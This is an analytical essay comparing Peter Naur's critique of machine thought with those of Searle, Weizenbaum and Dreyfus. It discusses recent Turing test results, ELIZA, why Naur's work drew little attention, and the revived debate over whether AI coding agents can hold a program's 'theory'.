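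Naur did name the property, plasticity, so others can check his claim. It fails if taken literally, because computer memory is plastic too. A defender could reply that a chatbot's connection strengths normally stay fixed after training, so a conversation does not change them as it changes a brain. That difference is real, but patients with severe amnesia, who form almost no new lasting memories of events, can still follow a conversation and reason about it. Although their brains remain plastic in other ways, their case suggests that thinking does not require a lasting record of each thought.

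Searle's water pipes are also a problem for Naur. A plumber could fit valves that open a little wider whenever water flows through two neighbouring pipes at once, and the pipes would then be plastic in much the sense that Naur's theory requires. Searle would deny that the pipes understood anything, and if he is right, the brain must contribute more than plasticity. But if plasticity is enough, it is hard to see why pipes or computers could not think.

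### The Turing test in 2025

Searle called the Turing test "unashamedly behavioristic" because it judges a mind only by its outward behavior. The man in Searle's Chinese room would pass the test in Chinese without understanding the language. Naur objected instead to the notion of thinking that, in his view, underlies the test.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the test with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. Some of the language models had instructions to adopt a persona, an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang and mostly replies in fewer than five words. The researchers also included ELIZA, Weizenbaum's simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were not just guessing. Across 1,023 games,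 interrogators took the machine for the human this often:

| Machine | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning. Against GPT-4.5 with the persona, interrogators were right 27% of the time. A smaller experiment, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), repeated the test in Finland, where the researchers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. With so few games, the experiment could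 easily have missed a moderate ability among judges to spot the machine.

Searle had assumed from the start that a machine might pass, so none of this refutes him. He even agreed that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit a sufficiently humanlike robot with a mind, until one learned that it ran on a formal program. But the result doesn't support him either, because it doesn't show whether GPT-4.5 understood the conversation. Some of his critics asked how anyone knows that other people understand, if not by their behaviour. Searle replied that he was asking what understanding is, not how people detect it. The distinction is fair, but it helps less now that people have to judge machines that behave as if they understand.

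The experiment's details partly support Naur's doubts about the test. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the better clues that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen concluded that the test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence directly. But the winning program handled casual, unpredictable language well enough to seem more human than real people did, and Naur's claim that people don't read by rules doesn't explain how a machine could do that.

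People who use chatbots also disagree about how close chatbots come to human thought. In an exchange between two clinicians, Frances and Radomisli (2026), Frances reported seeing the brain "much more in chatbot terms" and compared an older person's search for a word to a chatbot's statistical calculation. Radomisli replied that it was tempting to give facile answers. Frances's comparison makes it harder to dismiss language models merely because they predict words. But Frances already has a thought to convey when searching for a word. Searle would ask whether the chatbot has anything to convey, and we can't tell that from a similarity in how the two find words.

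### ELIZA

Weizenbaum's doubts about chatbots began with one he had written himself. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained how his program, which ran at MIT, turned a typed sentence into a reply:

1. ELIZA scans the sentence for keywords and picks the one with the highest rank.
2. A rule attached to that keyword splits the sentence. "It seems that you hate me" becomes "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
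3. A second rule drops the first part, changes the pronouns and adds a stock phrase, which gives "What makes you think I hate you".
4. If ELIZA finds no keyword, it makes an empty remark or returns to something the user typed earlier.

The best-known set of rules, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's words into questions. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that the impression of being understood comes from the patient.

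Weizenbaum hoped that explaining the program would destroy its magic, but people's reactions startled him. In a passage quoted in David Berry's *The Limits of Computation*, he recalled how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with DOCTOR. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could use it alone. Three psychiatrists suggested in 1966 that such a system could handle several hundred patients an hour.

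ELIZA still fooled some people in the 2025 experiment, but often for a different reason. Many interrogators who judged it human did so because it didn't match their idea of an AI system. One did not think an AI "would be so rude".

Searle drew a sharper line than Weizenbaum between understanding and its absence. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967), Weizenbaum argued that neither people nor machines can understand absolutely, and that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation. Searle agreed that understanding comes in degrees, but insisted that a programmed computer has none.

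### Decisions that computers should not make

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum moved the argument from what computers can do to what people should let them do. He granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, but held that they "ought not be given such tasks". He thought they might even reach correct decisions, but always on grounds that no human being should accept. He also distinguished deciding from choosing. According to Just Tech's summary of the book, a decision can ultimately be programmed, while a choice comes from judgement, which can include emotions and other non-mathematical factors.

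Weizenbaum did not grant machines every ability. Lederberg (1976), a geneticist who reviewed Weizenbaum's book, read him as also predicting that machines would never match human creative imagination. Weizenbaum's moral argument does not depend on that prediction, which looks poor after the mathematics machines produced in 2026.

Weizenbaum's moral argument rests partly on the claim that computers will always lack compassion and wisdom. This is a claim about what machines can be, so some of the objections to Searle's argument apply to it too. The argument also omits the harm of refusing a machine's help. If a program sent fewer innocent people to prison than judges do, keeping the judges would send more innocent people to prison. Weizenbaum could answer that a defendant is owed a judge who knows what prison means to a person, but he would have to explain why that matters more than getting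 the verdict right.

Weizenbaum's other argument, about responsibility, is stronger. In 1972 he had warned that once people rely on a computer's output, no human is responsible for "what the machine says" and nobody has any basis for challenging it. This could be true of a very accurate machine, whether or not it understands anything. A law could require a person to answer for each decision and give reasons for it, but a legislature would first have to decide that it wants more than accuracy from a court, which is much of what Weizenbaum was arguing.

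Naur, by contrast, argues almost entirely about how to describe thought. DIKU reports that he thought the way computers handle data could not be compared to the way people make decisions. Even if he was right, that doesn't settle which decisions people should give to computers. For example, a calculator doesn't add the way a person does, but few people object to using one for a tax return.

Naur disliked much of what people did with computers. In the 2015 interview *Beyond what we imagined*, Carmichael asked him whether anything he had expected of computing had failed to happen. Naur said that many public applications were misguided, which he called a major problem but one "that I don't do much about". He complained of badly made systems, needless yearly upgrades and millions of computers used for "superficial entertainment". He also said that people have no chance to say what they need from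 the software they use. Weizenbaum might have built an ethical argument on that last complaint, since it concerns who gets to decide. Naur left it as a remark in a short conversation. When Carmichael asked for predictions, he said he had none, except that he feared computing would "continue in the sad direction".

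## Why Naur's critique drew less attention

Scholars have cited Searle's Chinese Room paper far more often than Naur's award lecture. Crossref, a registry where publishers record citations, listed 2,992 citations of Searle's paper on 25 April 2024. A later count for the lecture gave 18. Searle's paper is 27 years older, but that explains little of the difference, since it averaged nearly 70 citations a year and Naur's lecture about one. Crossref misses most blogs, where many of Naur's readers write.

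Few writers place Naur beside the better-known critics. The historian Edgar Daylight comes closest in *Michael A. Jackson* (2015), where he names Naur with Dreyfus and the philosophers James Fetzer and Brian Cantwell Smith. Daylight groups them because, in his account, they all hold that logic and strict rules are not always enough for understanding a computer program, since a program can be a model of the real world as well as a mathematical object. This is a view about software, and someone could hold it and still expect machines to think.

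### Naur's explanation

Naur blamed ideology. He said in the lecture that psychologists accepted only descriptions of mental life inspired by the computer, and treated any other kind as "inadmissible and unpublishable". His main target was cognitivism, the view that the mind processes information held in inner representations, much as a computer does. He thought computing journals had started to suppress criticism of it too, and Naur gave three examples:

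- In November 1995 Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), printed an article by the psychologist George Miller about WordNet, a database of English words. Miller wrote that nobody understood well how people choose between the senses of an ambiguous word. Naur thought that people make no such choice, because the meaning simply comes to them by association as they talk. He sent the editor a letter about the defects of Miller's approach. The editor refused it, and Naur resigned from the ACM.
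- In the same year *Computing Reviews* rejected his review of a book on cognitive science by Barbara von Eckardt, whom he accused of confused notions of science, mental life and computing. He wrote no more reviews for the journal.
- Communications of the ACM also rejected his article "Computing as Science".

Journals later turned down his papers on the synapse-state theory as well.

Only Naur documented the rejections, and he inferred that the motive was ideological. He reported no editor's reasons, and editors refuse letters and articles for many other reasons. His publication record also fits badly with a general ban. *Computing Reviews* printed five of his reviews between 1985 and 1993, and *The Computer Journal* published the rejected review of von Eckardt in 1995. The ACM's own press reprinted his attack on the Turing test in a 1992 collection of his papers.

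Other critics of AI could also get published. In the same month as Miller's article, the Slovenian computing journal *Informatica* published a special issue, *Mind <> Computer* (1995), with the question "Were Dreyfus and Winograd right?" on its cover. Naur's paper on the Turing test had appeared nine years earlier, but the editors evidently thought of other people when they wanted to name skeptics.

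Suppression also can't explain why the lecture drew little attention after Communications of the ACM printed it in January 2007. Lemire, who thought it hard for a magazine to refuse a Turing Award winner, expected the lecture to start a debate, but judging by the citation count, it hardly did. Naur told his audience that a scientific breakthrough usually needs twenty years to win acceptance and that he was at the start of that period, which ends in January 2027.

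### Psychology from 1910

Naur made his theory hard to find. A first version of his book on psychology came out in Danish in 2002, and he published the English version himself in 2005. He could fairly have replied that journals would not publish the theory, so his self-publishing was partly a result of the neglect.

Naur's reliance on psychology and physiology from before about 1910 probably did more damage. A referee at a neuroscience journal would surely have asked what the theory added to the research of the following ninety years, and which experiment could disprove it. This is a guess, because the referees' reports are not public, but the response to the 2007 lecture in Copenhagen gives it some support.

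The blog post *Peter Naur's Turing Award speech* reports that the whole computer science faculty attended the lecture. The blogger admired Naur's earlier work and described him as "a bit of a rogue" who was right often enough that people did not dismiss him entirely. He also credited Naur with continuing to submit his ideas to journals. Readers were harsher. One wrote that Naur had been a great scientist in the sixties "but he's a kook now", and the blogger replied that this was more or less his impression too. Another reader, who had no cognitivist ideology to defend, listed seven ways in which brains differ from computers, and so agreed with Naur's main conclusion, but called his model "unpublishably primitive".

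People who liked Naur were kinder but didn't engage with his ideas much more. The obituary in Communications of the ACM quoted the lecture's conclusion but did not discuss it. In the obituary, Vint Cerf, a former ACM president, said that Naur "seemed to be onto some very intriguing notions" about the brain.

Naur also insulted most of the people who might have taken up his ideas. For the 2005 book he examined 51 encyclopedia articles by 63 psychologists and found fallacies that marred most of them. He called the psychotherapy of the day "quackery on a continental scale". Editors would have had to find referees for his papers among these psychologists' colleagues. His likeliest allies were philosophers who shared his distrust of rules, but he had dismissed the thinkers they admired in the *Antiphilosophical Dictionary*. He had also lost friends in computing. He and Edsger Dijkstra, a leading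 advocate of mathematical rigour in programming, were very close in the early 1960s, but Daylight recounts in *An interview with Peter Naur* (2011) that the friendship ended within the decade. Nobody can measure how many readers Naur lost through these quarrels, but they certainly left few people with a reason to argue his case.

### The critics whom AI researchers answered

Dreyfus got an answer despite his rudeness. In January 1968 Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, drafted a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (Papert, 1968). Its section "Computers Can't Play Chess" has a subsection called "Nor Can Dreyfus". A chess program had beaten Dreyfus while one of his papers was in press.

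Papert separated three claims that he thought Dreyfus ran together:

1. There is some limit to what computers can do in principle.
2. Research in artificial intelligence has stagnated.
3. The limit lies only a little beyond what programs can already do.

Papert thought the first was either vague or trivial, since people have limits too. He denied the second, and thought Dreyfus went most wrong on the third, where he had to be specific. For instance, Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry in turn, and concluded that the search must take too long. Papert was right that programmers knew faster methods, and that the failure of one method does not make a problem unsolvable. But he was too confident about progress, given how little researchers achieved on common sense over the next twenty years.

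Papert gave reasons for replying to Dreyfus. Many people praised Dreyfus's papers because they liked the conclusions, and Dreyfus had accused Simon by name of making misleading claims. Leaving Dreyfus's criticism unanswered could have harmed the field's reputation, and Dreyfus taught at the same institute as Papert.

One passage of Papert's 1968 memo also applies to Naur, who had not yet written about the subject. Papert warned against assuming that a machine must work the way our minds seem to us to work to get the same result. He added that this impression tells us little even about how our brains work. An AI researcher who had accepted this would have found little in Naur's 1986 paper that seemed to need a new reply.

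Searle's opponents answered him in the same issue of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints a "target article" together with comments from other researchers. Cambridge University Press's *Crossref Citations* lists Minsky and the philosophers Jerry Fodor and John Haugeland among those who commented. The format guaranteed Searle a debate that later writers could cite, while Naur's lecture had no accompanying comments.

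Weizenbaum's book also provoked a quarrel. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", reviewed it under the title "An Unreasonable Book" and called it moralistic and incoherent. Weizenbaum was a computer scientist, like Naur, so Naur's profession cannot by itself explain why AI researchers ignored him.

Naur's critique probably drew less attention than Searle's partly because Naur had no thought experiment as easy to grasp as the Chinese Room. Searle's story takes a minute to tell, and a listener can argue with it without having read anything. Naur's Mozart example makes its point only after an explanation of five layers of synapses. Searle's paper has drawn far more attention than most philosophy by any measure. The lack of a simple thought experiment can't be the whole explanation, though, because Dreyfus had no comparable one and Papert still answered him at length.

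Timing and choice of target seem more important. Dreyfus, Weizenbaum and Searle all published their main attacks by 1980, while symbolic AI dominated the field, and all three discussed programs that living researchers had written and were proud of. Naur's main attack on AI came out in 1986 and concerned a paper by Turing, who had died in 1954. By the time of the award lecture, many AI researchers had turned from hand-written rules to programs that learn from data, and Naur was mostly accusing psychologists. Hardly anyone who built AI systems would have thought he meant their work. This explanation is also an inference, but it fits all four cases.

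### One paper neglected, another revived

Naur's paper on intuition in programming was also neglected. In *Intuition in Software Development Revisited*, Beynon, Boyatt and Chan found only a handful of citations of it in the ACM's records, some by Naur himself. They attributed this to the way computer scientists think about programs. On the classical view, a program needs a precise specification before anyone can ask whether it is correct, and the programmer's immediate sense of what it does has no official role.

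One example is the software for a railway crossing. A formal specification defines how variables such as the position of the barrier and the state of the lights must relate, but doesn't give their current values. Anyone looking at a real crossing sees the barrier in a particular position. A spreadsheet is closer to ordinary experience because it shows current values, and a user who changes one can immediately see the effects.

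Beynon and colleagues were also promoting their own method of building software, so they had an interest in the diagnosis. The diagnosis may be right, but it doesn't explain why the same profession came to embrace "Programming as Theory Building", which Naur published at about the same time and which depends just as heavily on intuition. A likely reason is that the paper explains why software goes bad when the people who wrote it leave, which gives programmers an argument to take to their managers.

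Even that paper took a long time to become popular. A blogger who recommended it in 2016 still called it "often-overlooked". In 2025 and 2026 programmers were discussing it widely because companies had begun to use language models to write code.

### Theory building and language models

The blogger Dave (2025) uses Naur's essay against language models in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*, and cheerfully admits that he is arguing from authority. He borrows Ryle's example of a farmer who makes a path. The farmer can stroll along the finished path, but making it meant digging and carrying gravel. Dave argues that a programmer likewise gets a theory by working on the program. In his view, language models only take in the texts that such work leaves behind, so they have no theory, and their apparent ability to explain a program is an illusion.

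In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, Goedecke accepts Naur's account of programming but doubts that it rules out machines. He points out that the logs of AI agents are full of guesses about how a program works, attempts to check them, and corrections. When he looks for a bug, he usually has one or more agents look for it at the same time, and sometimes they find it first. He does not believe that anyone could debug a million-line program without a theory of it.

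Goedecke's argument is stronger. An agent that reads a program, changes it, runs the tests and learns that it was wrong is doing the digging. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) also provides some evidence from inside the models. It reports that simple statistical tests of a model's internal activity while it edits code can recover properties of the current program and even of versions it has not yet written. These tests show that the information is present, but they do not by themselves show that the model uses it.

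Dave's word "illusion" also goes beyond the essay. A machine that could reliably explain a program, answer questions about it and change it sensibly would have a theory of it, by the definition Naur took from Ryle. Dave needs a premise like Searle's, that performance is not enough for understanding, to say that the machine would only appear to have one.

The agents do have a weakness Naur would have recognised, since they keep no theory between sessions and must rebuild it each time from the code and documents. Goedecke rejects about 80% of what his agents produce because it does not fit his own understanding of the system. This is a little like Naur's story of the second compiler group, whose patches would have spoiled the design. But some of the agents' work is good, which counts against Naur's claim that rebuilding a theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible". The computer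 scientist Donald Knuth had already rejected that claim, in a passage Miller quotes in *Defending the Incommunicability of Programs*. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) goes further and reverses Naur's view, arguing that because agents forget, the theory must live outside them, mainly in the code.

Miller replies, correctly, that a theory is an ability and that no text is an ability. Miller concludes that only a human can have a theory, but this doesn't follow, because a running agent is not a text either.

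So most of the revived interest is in Naur's view of programming, though a few of his new readers reach a conclusion about AI much like his. *The fundamental misunderstanding fueling AI coding hype* describes AI agents as "ontologically incapable" of replacing its author, a developer who was already convinced of this before he read Naur and was looking for a way to argue for it. Neither Dave nor Goedecke mentions James, the synapse-state theory or the award lecture.

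Goedecke nevertheless comes close to the lecture's last point. He suggests that agents might keep their theories if they could change their own connection strengths as they work, which is roughly the plasticity Naur said computers lack. Goedecke treats this ability as a likely next step in engineering.
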